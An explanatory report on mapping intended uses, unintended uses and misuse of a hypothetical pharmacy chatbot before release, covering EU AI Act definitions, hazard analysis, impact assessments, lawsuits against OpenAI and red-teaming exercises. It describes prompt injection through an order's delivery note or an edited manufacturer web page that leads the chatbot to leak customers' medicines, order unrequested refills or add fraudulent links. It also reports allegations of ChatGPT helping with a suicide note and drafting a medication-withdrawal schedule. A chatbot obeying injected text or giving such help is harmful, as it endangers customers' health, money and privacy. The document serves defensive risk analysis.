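# Mapping intended and unintended uses of conversational AI to assess the risk of misuse

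## Intended use, unintended use, misuse and hazard analysis

A conversational agent, or chatbot, is software that holds a dialogue with people in ordinary language. Many chatbots can also use tools such as search, email or a customer database, so they can act as well as talk. Before releasing one, a developer has to say what it is for, work out what else people will do with it, and decide which of those uses could cause serious harm. The terms for this work come partly from product law and partly from safety engineering, the study of how accidents happen in aircraft, chemical plants and other dangerous systems.

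A hypothetical pharmacy chain has a chatbot that answers questions about medicines, reads the order histories of logged-in customers, and places refill requests, which a pharmacist approves or rejects. The chain offers the chatbot to adult customers who want help with their own prescriptions, and rents the underlying language model from an outside company.

A customer asks a pharmacy chain's chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood-pressure tablets, which is the kind of question the chatbot is meant to answer. Another customer asks how much of his own painkiller he can give his dog. The chain didn't plan for that question, but anyone who has worked behind a pharmacy counter would have expected it. A schoolboy uses the chatbot to translate his French homework. A fraudster uses it to write a text message, in the chain's name, asking people to confirm their card details.

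### Kinds of use

The *intended use* of a system is the purpose, users and conditions that its developer has declared for it. The European Union's AI Act has a close equivalent, "intended purpose", which the European Commission's *Article 3* page gives as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", including the intended setting and circumstances. Under the Act, that purpose is whatever the provider has specified in the instructions for use, the technical documentation, and the promotional or sales materials and statements. Because advertising counts, a poster in the chain's shops that promised answers for the whole family, pets included, would bring the dog question within the intended purpose, even if the engineers hadn't planned for it.

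Any use outside the intended use is *unintended use*, whether harmless like the homework, mistaken like the dog's painkiller, or hostile like the message about card details. Some of it is also *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, which Article 3 defines as use that departs from the intended purpose but could come about through "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or through the system's contact with other software, such as another AI system. *Recital 65*, in the Act's explanatory preamble, applies the idea to systems the Act classes as high-risk, using the test of "readily predictable human behaviour".

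This definition of "misuse" includes well-meant mistakes, such as the dog owner's question to the wrong chatbot. It also covers cases where no person is typing. For example, a customer's own AI assistant might send the chatbot a refill request every time a calendar reminder fires, whether or not the tablets have run out. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated in October 2026), the EU amended the Act in 2026, and it takes full effect only in 2028. *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reprints the amended text, which keeps both definitions word for word.

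*Adversarial misuse* means deliberately using or manipulating a system to cause harm or gain something forbidden. It includes misuse of functions that work as designed. In *prompt injection*, one form of manipulation, someone places text in material the chatbot reads, such as the delivery note on an order, and the chatbot treats that text as an instruction.

Researchers disagree about whether "misuse" includes accidents. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) uses "misuse case" for any way an adversary or intended user could misuse a system, whether maliciously or accidentally. *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024) counts only deliberate use and excludes accidents and malfunctions. The narrower definition suits the study of attackers, but the wider one is safer for work before release, because a developer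 who adopted the narrower one would need a separate list for accidental misuse. A written *misuse case* is a short, structured description of who could misuse the system, for what purpose, how and with what harm.

### Hostile use inside the intended function

For any use of a chatbot, it helps to ask separately whether the designers built it for that kind of request and whether the person making the request means harm.

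| | Benign intent | Hostile intent |
|---|---|---|
| **Inside the intended use** | A customer asks about ibuprofen and blood-pressure tablets, then requests her usual refill | A customer requests each refill of his sleeping tablets on the first permitted day and sells them |
| **Outside the intended use** | A dog owner asks for a dose for the dog; a schoolboy has his homework translated | A fraudster has the chatbot write a message in the chain's name asking for card details |

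The man selling his sleeping tablets is the difficult case because he is a real customer with a real prescription, and his requests look like anybody else's. If the chain blocked every off-topic request, it would not affect him. Intent is also hard to judge from a question. A frightened parent and a would-be poisoner can ask how much paracetamol is dangerous in the same words, and the chatbot has no other information.

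A list of out-of-scope uses is therefore not a list of misuses. The pharmacy's list would include the homework, which is harmless, and omit the reseller. If the chain's terms restrict the refill service to the customer's own treatment, resale is outside the intended use on paper. That clause may be useful if the chain later wants to close the reseller's account, but it doesn't change how the refill function responds to him. For the same reason, Barrett and colleagues count intended users among the possible adversaries if they take harmful actions with the system.

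Some evidence suggests that misuse of this plain sort is common. Marchal and colleagues collected 191 cases of generative AI misuse from media reports published between January 2023 and March 2024. In most, people used easily accessible capabilities that required little technical skill, not sophisticated attacks, and some of these uses broke no terms of service. Reports of attacks on the AI systems themselves mostly described researchers' demonstrations. The data cover image, audio and video tools as well as chatbots, they are more than two years old, and covert misuse rarely makes the news, so the proportions can't be assumed to hold for a pharmacy. The cases do show that a developer who looks only for sophisticated attacks will miss a lot of ordinary misuse.

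### From a cause to a harm

Once the chain knows who might misuse the chatbot, it still has to work out what could go wrong. For this, safety engineers distinguish several concepts that people conflate in everyday speech. A *loss* is an outcome that a stakeholder finds unacceptable, such as an injury or a leak of private data. A *hazard* is a state of the system that, in bad enough conditions, leads to a loss. Both definitions follow Leveson and Thomas (2018), whose handbook teaches System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA).

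Suppose a doctor lowers a customer's dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, and writes a new prescription, but nobody cancels the old one, which still has refills left. The customer asks the chatbot for her usual tablets. It finds the old strength in her order history and requests a refill. The pharmacist would notice the error on a quiet day, but he is busy and approves the request. The customer does not read the label, and two weeks later she is in hospital with internal bleeding.

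The loss is the bleeding. The hazard is the active request for the wrong strength. Its causes are the uncancelled prescription and a chatbot that interprets "usual" as "last ordered". The rushed pharmacist and the unread label are the bad conditions that turned the hazard into a loss.

Hazards are separated from their causes because the same hazard can arise in many ways. A husband might order from his wife's account by mistake, or somebody with a grudge and a stolen password might do it on purpose. If the team lists "out-of-date prescription record" as a hazard, it will fix the record and overlook the stolen password. Leveson and Thomas warn against this and advise analysts to describe hazards as states of the whole system, without referring to individual components.

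A hazard is something the system's designers can control, whereas a loss may also depend on conditions they cannot. In Leveson and Thomas's example, engineers at a nuclear plant can control a release of radioactive material but not the wind. Similarly, the pharmacy chain can stop a wrong request but cannot make customers read labels. The analyst chooses where the system ends. The chain could reasonably count its pharmacists as part of the system, in which case the hazard becomes a medicine of the wrong strength leaving the counter. Wherever the boundary is drawn, a hazard must be something the developer never wants to happen. "The chatbot discusses medicines" could precede an injury, but it is not a hazard because the product is meant to do this, just as an aircraft is meant to fly.

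Negating a hazard gives a *safety constraint*, a condition the system must satisfy to prevent the hazard. In this example, the constraint would be that every refill request matches the customer's current prescription. The constraint does not specify how the chain should achieve this, which is an advantage at an early stage.

*Risk* is the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity, and Article 3 of the AI Act defines it in nearly the same way. In the warfarin case, the severity is high. The likelihood is the product of four probabilities, each conditional on the ones before: that a doctor changes a dose and leaves the old prescription open, that the chatbot picks the old strength, that the pharmacist misses it, and that the customer takes the tablets. If the chatbot read the strength back and asked the customer to check it against her doctor's latest instructions, one of those probabilities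 would fall. The risk that remains after such safeguards is the *residual risk*.

Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, does not accept this account of risk. She ties risk to how well a system's controls can enforce its safety constraints, not to the probability of failures. Her view is appealing before release because the chain has no record of how often its chatbot picks the wrong strength.

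### Where hazard analysis came from

The oldest methods examine a system piece by piece. By the 1940s, engineers were applying Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA), a table of the ways each component can fail and the effects, to military technology (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024, *From Silos to Systems*). Two other methods had emerged by the 1960s. In fault tree analysis, engineers work backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could produce it. In a Hazard and Operability Study (HAZOP), which comes from the chemical industry, a team applies guide words such as "other than" to each design intention to find dangerous deviations. All three methods suited machines whose parts wear out and break. Software does neither, and in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson pointed to accidents in which every component had met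 its specification, including the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. The sensors on its landing legs gave false signals as the legs unfolded, which was normal for them. The software treated these signals as a landing and shut down the engines about 40 metres above the surface. Leveson proposed treating safety as a matter of control, with accidents happening when nothing enforces the constraints on how the parts of a system, including people, interact. STPA grew out of that model. The warfarin case is similar, since the database returned exactly what it held.

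### Why chatbots strain these methods

An FMEA table starts from a list of parts or functions, but people talk to a chatbot about whatever they like. *ARGOS* (2026), a paper about robots, criticizes recent tools that automate hazard analysis for assuming a fixed list of functions, an assumption that fails once people command the robot in open-ended language. This criticism applies only partly to the pharmacy chatbot. Nobody can list the questions that customers will ask, but the chatbot has just two tools, one for reading order histories and one for placing refill requests, and a team can go through what might go wrong with each.

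The chatbot's answers also vary. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that traditional safety arguments assume the same input will give the same output. A language model's behaviour shifts with the wording of the prompt, and its makers discover many of its abilities only after training. Fifty good answers about ibuprofen are some evidence of safety, but they do not show how the chatbot will respond when a customer misspells the drug's name or mentions a kidney problem halfway through the conversation. Lee and colleagues add that the company that owns the model may change it without notice, so the chatbot the pharmacy chain tested may not be the one its customers are using a month later.

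Unlike a pump, which does one job, the model underneath the pharmacy chatbot can also translate French and write persuasive messages, and the pharmacy chain takes on those abilities even if it doesn't want them. Barrett and colleagues say that a wide search for uses and misuses may be particularly important for developers of general-purpose models. A company that builds on such a model inherits much of the problem, even if its own product is narrow.

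Leveson and Thomas observe that failure probabilities make sense only if failures are random, and that software and people do not meet this condition. People who deliberately misuse a chatbot can look for its weaknesses, which a physical process such as corrosion cannot do. A person whom the chatbot has refused can reword the request, try again tomorrow and tell others what worked, so a low success rate in last month's tests is a poor guide to how often misuse will succeed next month.

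The older methods are still useful. Leveson notes that STPA treats intentional and unintentional causes of a loss alike, so one analysis can cover both a stolen password and an uncancelled prescription. Rismani and colleagues applied STPA to three AI systems, including a model for predicting sepsis in premature babies and a text-to-image generator. They found that its main steps carried over with a few adaptations, which is encouraging, although none of the three systems was a chatbot.

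### The order of the work

The development team first states the intended use, since unintended uses are defined against it. The team then lists the unintended uses and misuses it can think of, and checks the list against the ways people have actually manipulated and misused chatbots. It uses FMEA and HAZOP to examine the system component by component. It uses STPA to examine how people and software control the system and to search for *unsafe control actions*, which are commands that lead to a hazard because they are missing, wrong, mistimed or of the wrong duration. The team then rates the risks of the hazards it has found, which helps it decide what requirements the chatbot must meet and what tests it must pass. The results go into a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The decision whether to release the system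 is based on this safety case. The analysis may still have missed something important, and the team has to revisit it whenever the chatbot, the model or its users change.

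## Stating what the chatbot is for and what the developer answers for

A statement of intended use is precise enough when two colleagues can read the same conversation separately and agree on whether it is part of the chatbot's job. "A helpful assistant for our customers" fails that test because it covers the ibuprofen question, the French homework and arguably the conversation about the dog. Since it excludes nothing, no one can use it to list unintended uses.

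### What goes into the statement

ISO/IEC 42005, *AI system impact assessment* (2025), is a voluntary international standard that gives guidance on impact assessments, which are written studies of how an AI system could affect people and society. It is intended for organizations of any size that develop, provide or use AI. The standard supplies a set of fields to fill in, beginning with the system's description, capabilities, purpose, intended uses and unintended uses. Other fields cover the geographical area and languages, the environment in which the system will run, and the people with a stake in it.

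Purpose, intended use and capability are easy to confuse. The purpose is the benefit the chatbot is meant to provide, such as saving a customer a wait at the pharmacy counter. The intended uses are the tasks the customer does with it to get that benefit. A capability is anything the chatbot can do, wanted or unwanted, so translating French is one of the pharmacy chatbot's capabilities even though no intended use requires it.

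The standard covers unintended uses in clause 6.3.5, as part of the system's description. It covers reasonably foreseeable misuse in clause 6.8.3, among the system's impacts and under the same heading as its failures. This separation suits a chatbot because an entry under unintended uses marks the limits of what the product is for, while an entry under misuse has to explain who could get hurt. The French homework needs an entry only under unintended uses. The dog's painkiller needs one in both places, because a human dose can poison a dog. The case of the man who resells his sleeping tablets does little to help the chain define its product's limits, but it needs a full entry under misuse.

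In 2022, Microsoft published the *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template*, the form its own teams fill in. Its headings overlap heavily with the ISO ones. Microsoft wants each intended use written as a short scenario that includes who is using the system, for what task, and where they are at the time. The team then considers whether the system is fit for each use and whom it could help or harm. A later part of the form covers "unsupported uses", which the team has not designed or tested the system for. The term is useful because it refers to a lack of evidence. The pharmacy chain may not object to customers asking about doses for their dogs, but this use is unsupported because the chain has never tested the chatbot on veterinary doses.

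A developer writes a usage policy for users, and it consists mainly of prohibitions. OpenAI's usage policies, in the version of 29 October 2025, ban tailored advice that requires a licence, such as medical or legal advice, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. These bans do not define what ChatGPT is for.

The pharmacy chain rents its model, so it is subject to such a policy. If its supplier has a rule like OpenAI's, the chain must work out whether the chatbot complies. A pharmacist checks every refill request, but no pharmacist sees the answer about ibuprofen before the customer does. Whether that answer is "tailored" may depend on how much the chatbot uses her order history. The chain should settle this with the supplier before it finishes the statement.

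### The pharmacy chatbot's statement

A first version, using the ISO fields with separate lines for users, tools and exclusions, could look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Purpose** | To let customers check how to take their medicines, and order repeat supplies, without waiting for a pharmacist to be free |
| **Intended uses** | A customer asks how to take a medicine, what side effects it has, or whether it is safe with another medicine. A logged-in customer asks what she has ordered before. A logged-in customer requests a refill of a current prescription in her own name |
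| **Users** | Adults asking about their own medicines, with no medical training |
| **Setting** | The chain's website and app, at any hour, including when every shop is closed; the customer may be ill, tired or in a hurry |
| **Area and languages** | The country where the chain has its shops; English only |
| **Tools** | One tool reads the logged-in customer's order history. The other places a refill request, which a pharmacist approves or rejects |
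| **Exclusions** | Diagnosis; starting, stopping or changing the dose of a prescribed medicine; medicines for children, other adults or animals; emergencies; anything unrelated to medicines or orders |

Writing these lines exposes problems before the hazard analysis starts. The third intended use is refilling a *current* prescription, but the chatbot reads order histories, which record what the customer bought and not what her doctor now wants her to take. That gap caused the warfarin accident. The statement will be accurate only if the chain gives the chatbot access to prescription records or has the pharmacist check them for every request.

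The exclusion of children's medicines is harder. The chain knows that parents of feverish children will open the app at night to ask about paracetamol. It could widen the statement to include children's medicines, which would mean testing the chatbot on doses that vary with a child's weight, or it could keep the exclusion and have the chatbot refer these parents to an out-of-hours service. It can't reasonably write "adults only" and let the chatbot answer anyway. The same applies to the husband who orders for his disabled wife. The chain needs either to give carers a proper way to act for someone else or to have the chatbot refuse and tell him whom to call.

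"English only" may be the line in the table that customers break most often. The underlying model can probably converse in dozens of languages. A customer who is more comfortable in Polish will write in Polish and get a fluent answer that nobody at the chain has checked.

### A narrow statement or a broad one

The table is a narrow statement that names three uses and two tools. Its main advantage is that a team can analyse it. For each use, the team can write test questions, describe a good answer and decide who checks it. But the table leaves out much of what customers do, and developers may be tempted to blame someone else for any awkward use it omits. For high-risk systems, EU law prevents this by requiring providers to consider predictable behaviour outside the declared purpose.

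A narrow statement of purpose would be inaccurate for general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, because people use them for almost anything and the developers encourage it. "Helps people with any lawful task" is more accurate, but it excludes little beyond the items on a list of bans. A person who acts on a wrong answer about her medicine is using the assistant as intended, since answering questions about medicines is one of its purposes. Mistakes that would appear on the pharmacy chain's list of unintended uses therefore fall within the assistant's intended use, and a team that looks for hazards only among unintended uses will miss them.

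A workable compromise is to keep the broad statement and add narrow ones for areas where an error could injure somebody, such as medicines, self-harm and conversations with children. Microsoft's practice of assessing each use separately fits this approach well. But the developer has to choose the areas in advance, and may choose badly.

The pharmacy chain has a narrow product built on a broad model, so its statement is only as reliable as the limits it puts on the chatbot. The chain can check those limits easily by asking a trial version twenty questions from outside the statement. If the chatbot answers fifteen of them helpfully, the product is broad regardless of the statement, and the chain should either widen the statement or restrict the chatbot.

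### What EU law requires, and from when

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems it classes as high-risk to run a risk-management process that starts from the system's intended purpose. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system for that purpose. It must then estimate and evaluate the risks from both that use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, take into account what it learns from monitoring the system after release, and adopt measures against the risks. It must also test the system before release against performance measures set in advance, and consider whether the system could harm people under 18.

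Under *Recital 65*, the process continues throughout the system's life. The provider should document and explain the measures it chose and, where relevant, involve outside experts. The instructions for use should mention the circumstances in which foreseeable misuse could endanger people. Dealing with such misuse should not require extra training of the system, although the recital encourages providers to consider it. This matters to a company like the pharmacy chain, which probably can't retrain a model it rents. Its safeguards will have to be outside the model, in the tools' permissions, the checks on requests and the pharmacist's review.

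Under the Act, the chain is a provider because it offers the chatbot under its own name, even though another company built the model. Whether the chatbot is high-risk depends partly on its stated intended use. EU medical device law also goes by the purpose the manufacturer declares. Software meant to inform decisions about a particular patient's treatment can count as a medical device, which could make it high-risk under the Act. Stating that the chatbot "recommends the right dose for each customer" might be enough to make it high-risk. Stating that it gives general information about medicines is less likely to do so, though the chain would want a lawyer to confirm this.

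The 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk duties. For uses the Act lists by name, such as recruitment and credit scoring, the date moved from August 2026 to December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, it moved from August 2027 to August 2028. As of December 2026, Article 9 therefore does not yet apply to anyone. A system released before its date comes under the duties only if its design later changes significantly, though chatbots change often.

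Other duties already apply. Since August 2026, providers have had to make sure people know they are talking to an AI system, unless this is obvious. Companies that provide general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, which the European Commission has been able to enforce since August 2026.

The Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025 as a voluntary way for those companies to show that they comply. The Code's transparency chapter includes a form on which the company describes the uses it intends for its model, or those it restricts or prohibits, and the kinds of system others can build it into. The pharmacy chain should ask its supplier for this information, because a model whose maker has ruled out medical uses would be a poor choice.

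The Code's safety and security chapter concerns only the most capable models. It starts from large-scale dangers and hardly relies on intended use. Signatories must examine four dangers in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. This approach is sensible for a product with no single purpose. However, such an assessment would not cover a wrong answer about warfarin, so the chain can't rely on its supplier's safety work in place of its own.

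### Whether the terms of use shift responsibility

In their terms of use, developers also forbid some uses and tell people that they rely on the chatbot at their own risk. One issue in a growing number of American lawsuits against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is whether such terms shift responsibility to the user.

The best known case is *Raine v. OpenAI*. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* alleges, among other things, that ChatGPT offered to help him write a suicide note, according to Carrier Management (2025). In its answer, filed on 25 November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death and said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company added that he had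 described having suicidal thoughts for years before he first used ChatGPT.

In the filing that Futurism reproduced, OpenAI also pleaded that any harm came at least partly from his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". According to TechSpot, the company relied on its terms, which it argued prohibited users from asking for advice about self-harm and told them not to treat the output as their only source of truth. Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* adds that OpenAI cited its restrictions on users under 18. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*, the company's lawyers also argued that he had disguised his intentions to get past the chatbot's warnings.

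The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the answer disturbing and said OpenAI had ignored the damning facts the family put forward. The family accuses the company of releasing GPT-4o, the model involved, despite concerns about its safety and its tendency to flatter users. No court has yet decided which of the parties' claims are true.

OpenAI's answer argues both that the death would have happened anyway and that the use was unforeseeable. These arguments are independent, and the terms of use weaken only the second. California's standard jury instruction on product misuse requires the defendant to prove that the misuse was so extraordinary that the defendant could not reasonably have foreseen it. A company that bans conversations about self-harm, or whose chatbot refers people to crisis services, has plainly thought of such conversations. The ban and the referrals may help OpenAI show that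 it took care, but they make it harder to argue that it could not have foreseen the use.

OpenAI could reply that a company can foresee that some users will talk about suicide without foreseeing how a particular user will get round its safeguards, and that it may not be at fault if those safeguards were reasonable. A jury in California can also reduce damages in proportion to the injured person's own share of the fault, so a user's breach of the terms might reduce the damages even if it did not defeat the claim. It is unclear how much weight these arguments deserve when the user is a suicidal teenager.

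OpenAI made a different argument about foreseeability in September 2026, when it asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The plaintiff, whose husband died in the attack, alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI argued that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The plaintiff has since told the court that the First Amendment's protection of free speech does not shield the company's conduct, as Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports.

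A developer with a very large number of users can know that some of them will be planning a crime, even though it may well be unable to tell which ones. A court deciding on a duty to warn may care mostly about what the company knew of a particular user. But a hazard analysis before release covers all users, so being unable to identify a violent user in advance doesn't justify leaving violent users out of the analysis.

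The Florida case shows another limit of terms of use, which are an agreement between the developer and the user. The victims of a shooting never agreed to them, and neither did the people who receive the fraudster's message in the pharmacy chain's name. A ban may give the developer grounds to close an account, but it is hard to see how it could pass responsibility to an outsider who is harmed.

In April 2026 a judge in San Francisco ordered OpenAI to keep blocking the account of a man whose former girlfriend said he would use ChatGPT to plan threats against her. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* gives both sides' versions of events. OpenAI said it suspended the account on 8 April, when it first learned of the situation, while her lawyer said the company had refused to act for months. The order was temporary and did not decide liability. The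 dates matter because a developer that has received a complaint about a named user can no longer claim that it had no way of knowing.

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims of safety, particularly to parents. The states also object to the claim that the product is generally trustworthy and reliable. The harms they allege include dangerous medical advice, the encouragement of delusions, and help with violence and suicide. Florida brought a similar suit in June, which a federal judge sent back to state court in September, according to Mealey's' *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*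 (2026).

A user's breach of the terms is a much weaker defense when the claim concerns the company's own promises. Age limits show how a company's promises and terms can differ. The states' complaints challenge the 12+ and 13+ age ratings that OpenAI claimed for its app, while in the Raine case OpenAI relied on its restrictions on under-18s. These positions may be consistent, because terms can allow teenagers to use an app with a parent's permission. Still, a developer that rates its app as suitable for 13-year-olds will struggle to argue that it could not foresee a 16-year-old using it. A pharmacy chain that advertises "answers you can trust" has the same problem if it tells customers in its terms not to rely on the answers.

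#### What courts have decided so far

No court appears to have ruled on whether a misuse defence succeeds when somebody blames a chatbot for an injury, and the decisions so far concern other points. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed against Character Technologies, whose chatbots allegedly contributed to a teenager's suicide, as Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reported. The ruling meant only that the claims were worth hearing, and the parties announced a settlement in January 2026, before any trial. In February 2026 a California court combined twelve cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Tech Justice Law Project's *ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation Coordinated in California JCCP*, written from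 the plaintiffs' side, notes that the court found the cases shared questions of law and fact. In April a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a wrongful-death case just because a similar one was under way in state court, as Courthouse News reported.

Disclaimers did help the developer in Walters v. OpenAI, in which a man sued for defamation after ChatGPT produced false statements about him. A Georgia court ruled for the company in May 2025. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the court found that the disclaimers and warnings meant no reasonable person could have taken the output for fact, and that OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors showed it had not been negligent. Defamation depends on what a reader would believe, so a warning bears directly on it. A warning does much less for somebody who has already taken the wrong tablet. The reasoning is also hard to apply to a chatbot like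 the pharmacy's, which can't serve its stated purpose of letting customers check how to take their medicines if no reasonable person would believe its answers.

Such clauses have less effect in Europe. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. A court must consider a product's reasonably foreseeable use when judging whether it is defective. A company cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person, though a court may reduce the compensation if that person was also at fault.

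A lawsuit filed in California in October 2026 concerns advice close to the pharmacy chain's own business. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege ChatGPT practised medicine without a licence by designing a schedule for coming off the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive. The allegation is unproven, but the request is an ordinary one that pharmacists hear from patients who dislike the side effects of their tablets.

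The pharmacy's statement already excludes stopping a medicine or changing its dose, and the chain could repeat the exclusion in its terms. But neither document affects what the chatbot does when a customer asks anyway after the shops have closed. The chain should therefore write down the chatbot's intended response for each exclusion. Here, it might warn that stopping suddenly can be dangerous, decline to give a schedule, and offer the number of an out-of-hours pharmacist.

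## Listing unintended uses and misuses before release

The pharmacy chain wrote its exclusions by thinking about its product. It also has to consider who will ignore them and who could do harm without breaking any of them. Developers seldom start by thinking about the people who will use a product. In *Farsight*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) asked 42 people at Google who build AI features to name possible harms of an email summarizer. Before they had any help, most began with faults in the feature, such as a wrong summary or careless data storage. Many said later that the hardest part was imagining how different people would use the summarizer.

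### From people to misuse cases

The team first lists everyone the chatbot could affect. *AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes direct stakeholders, who interact with a system or are immediately affected by it, from indirect ones, such as their families and the wider community. The chain's customers and the pharmacists who approve refills are direct stakeholders. Indirect stakeholders include a father whose son types for him, the people who receive the fraudster's text message, and those who buy the reseller's sleeping tablets.

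The team next lists the actors, meaning the people or systems that could use or affect the chatbot, and notes each actor's goal, access and skill. An actor doesn't have to be a customer or mean any harm. Access often matters more than skill. For example, a son who knows his father's password can order his father's tablets without any technical ability.

The team also lists the chatbot's functions, including abilities nobody asked for, such as translation. This can reveal functions missing from the statement of intended use. The chain's statement names only the order-history and refill tools. Suppose the team discovers that, whenever a customer asks about a medicine, the chain's own software fetches the manufacturer's web page and adds its text to the model's input. The statement omitted this because the chatbot doesn't call that software itself, but it means that anyone who can edit the page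 can add text to the model's input.

The team then crosses the actors with the functions and looks for dangerous pairings.

| Actor | Answers questions, using manufacturers' web pages | Reads the order history | Places refill requests | Writes and translates text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Confused patient.** Wants to take her tablets correctly; logged in; no technical skill | Mixes up two similar names and follows a correct answer about the wrong drug | Takes "last ordered" to mean "what I should be taking" | Forgets her first request, orders again elsewhere and takes a double dose | No danger found |
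| **Worried relative.** Wants to help his father; knows the password; no technical skill | Asks how to cut down tablets that he thinks make his father drowsy | Finds a medicine his father had kept private | Orders a medicine the doctor has stopped | Has dosing instructions translated for his father, with a mistake in the dose |
| **Fraudster.** Wants money; may have a stolen password; practised at deceiving people | No danger found | Learns what a customer takes and when she will need more | Orders medicines to collect and sell | Gets a message written in the chain's name |
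| **Outsider who controls a web page.** Wants to sell a product or do damage; has no account; some technical skill | Gets the chatbot to repeat false advice | Gets the chatbot to disclose a customer's medicines | Gets the chatbot to request something the customer didn't ask for | Gets a fraudulent link added to an answer |

The team can leave a cell blank if it writes down why. A real release needs more than four rows, including one for the reseller and one for the AI assistant that orders refills on a timer. The outsider is easy to forget because he never talks to the chatbot, but one altered page could affect every customer who asks about that medicine, even though none of them did anything unusual.

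The team writes a misuse case for each pairing where it can name somebody who would get hurt. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guide from the American standards institute about deliberate misuse of powerful general-purpose models, provides a good layout. It recommends identifying the actor, the chain of tasks that leads to the harm, what the model contributes to each task, and the harm itself. Barrett and colleagues also recommend noting whether the actor is attacking the system or using it to attack someone else. The example below describes the fraudster's use of the order history in full.

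| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Title** | A telephone call from a false pharmacy |
| **Actor** | A fraudster who has a customer's password |
| **Goal** | The customer's card details |
| **Functions used** | Reading the order history; writing text |
| **Tasks, with the chatbot's part in each** | Obtain the password: none. Log in: none. Find out what the customer takes and when she needs more: the chatbot can answer in one sentence, although the app's order page shows the same thing. Prepare a convincing call: the chatbot may draft it in the chain's own style. Phone the customer and ask for her card number to "release" the refill: none |
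| **Harm** | The customer loses money, and a stranger knows her medical history. She may distrust the chain's next genuine call and go without her tablets |
| **Direction** | Against the customer, not the chatbot |
| **Still to find out** | Whether the chatbot will draft such a call; whether the chain alerts customers to a login from a new device |

The chatbot contributes to only two of the five tasks, and the app already does one of those. The best safeguard may therefore be at the login page, which a team that looked only at the chatbot's answers would miss. In discussing more serious dangers, NIST also notes that harm often depends on a chain of tasks and that a model may help with only some of them.

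The same fields work for the worried relative, who means well but uses a shared password. NIST's draft excludes accidental harm, so a team that copies its format has to add cases like his.

### Ways to widen the list

The quality of the grid depends on who fills it in. Barrett and colleagues suggest including staff from product development, operations, user experience, policy and ethics, and adding security staff for the misuse cases. The pharmacy chain should also include someone who works behind a counter, because that person has already heard most of the questions customers ask.

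A workshop is the obvious way to bring these people together, and its format matters. Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, kept groups to four to seven people, reasoning that smaller groups have too few ideas and larger ones spend too long waiting to speak. Structured methods clearly work better than a blank canvas. In the futures wheel, a team imagines that the product has become common and repeatedly asks what would happen next. In empathy mapping, the team works through what a particular person would see, hear, think and feel. Each team had to choose one person it could relate to and one it couldn't. The pharmacy chain could adopt the same rule at no cost, and it has reason to, since its developers will find it much easier to imagine the worried son than his father.

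A quicker exercise is to go through each function three times, imagining a typical user, a vulnerable one and a malicious one. All three may type the same words. A question about the strongest laxative on sale is routine from most customers but worrying from someone with an eating disorder. The exercise keeps a team from designing only for calm, healthy adults. Because all three profiles are users, it misses the outsider with the web page and the people who receive the fraudster's messages. People also move between profiles, as when a typical customer has a fever and becomes vulnerable.

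Exploratory red teaming means giving people a trial version of the chatbot and asking them to find out what they can make it do, without setting a target. NIST's draft similarly suggests letting experts experiment freely with early versions of a model. Unlike a workshop, this shows what the chatbot actually does, such as whether it will answer in Polish. But people who enjoy this work will probably look for clever attacks, while Marchal and colleagues found that most reported misuse took little technical skill. The chain should ask some of its testers to behave like impatient customers instead.

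#### Questionnaires based on a taxonomy

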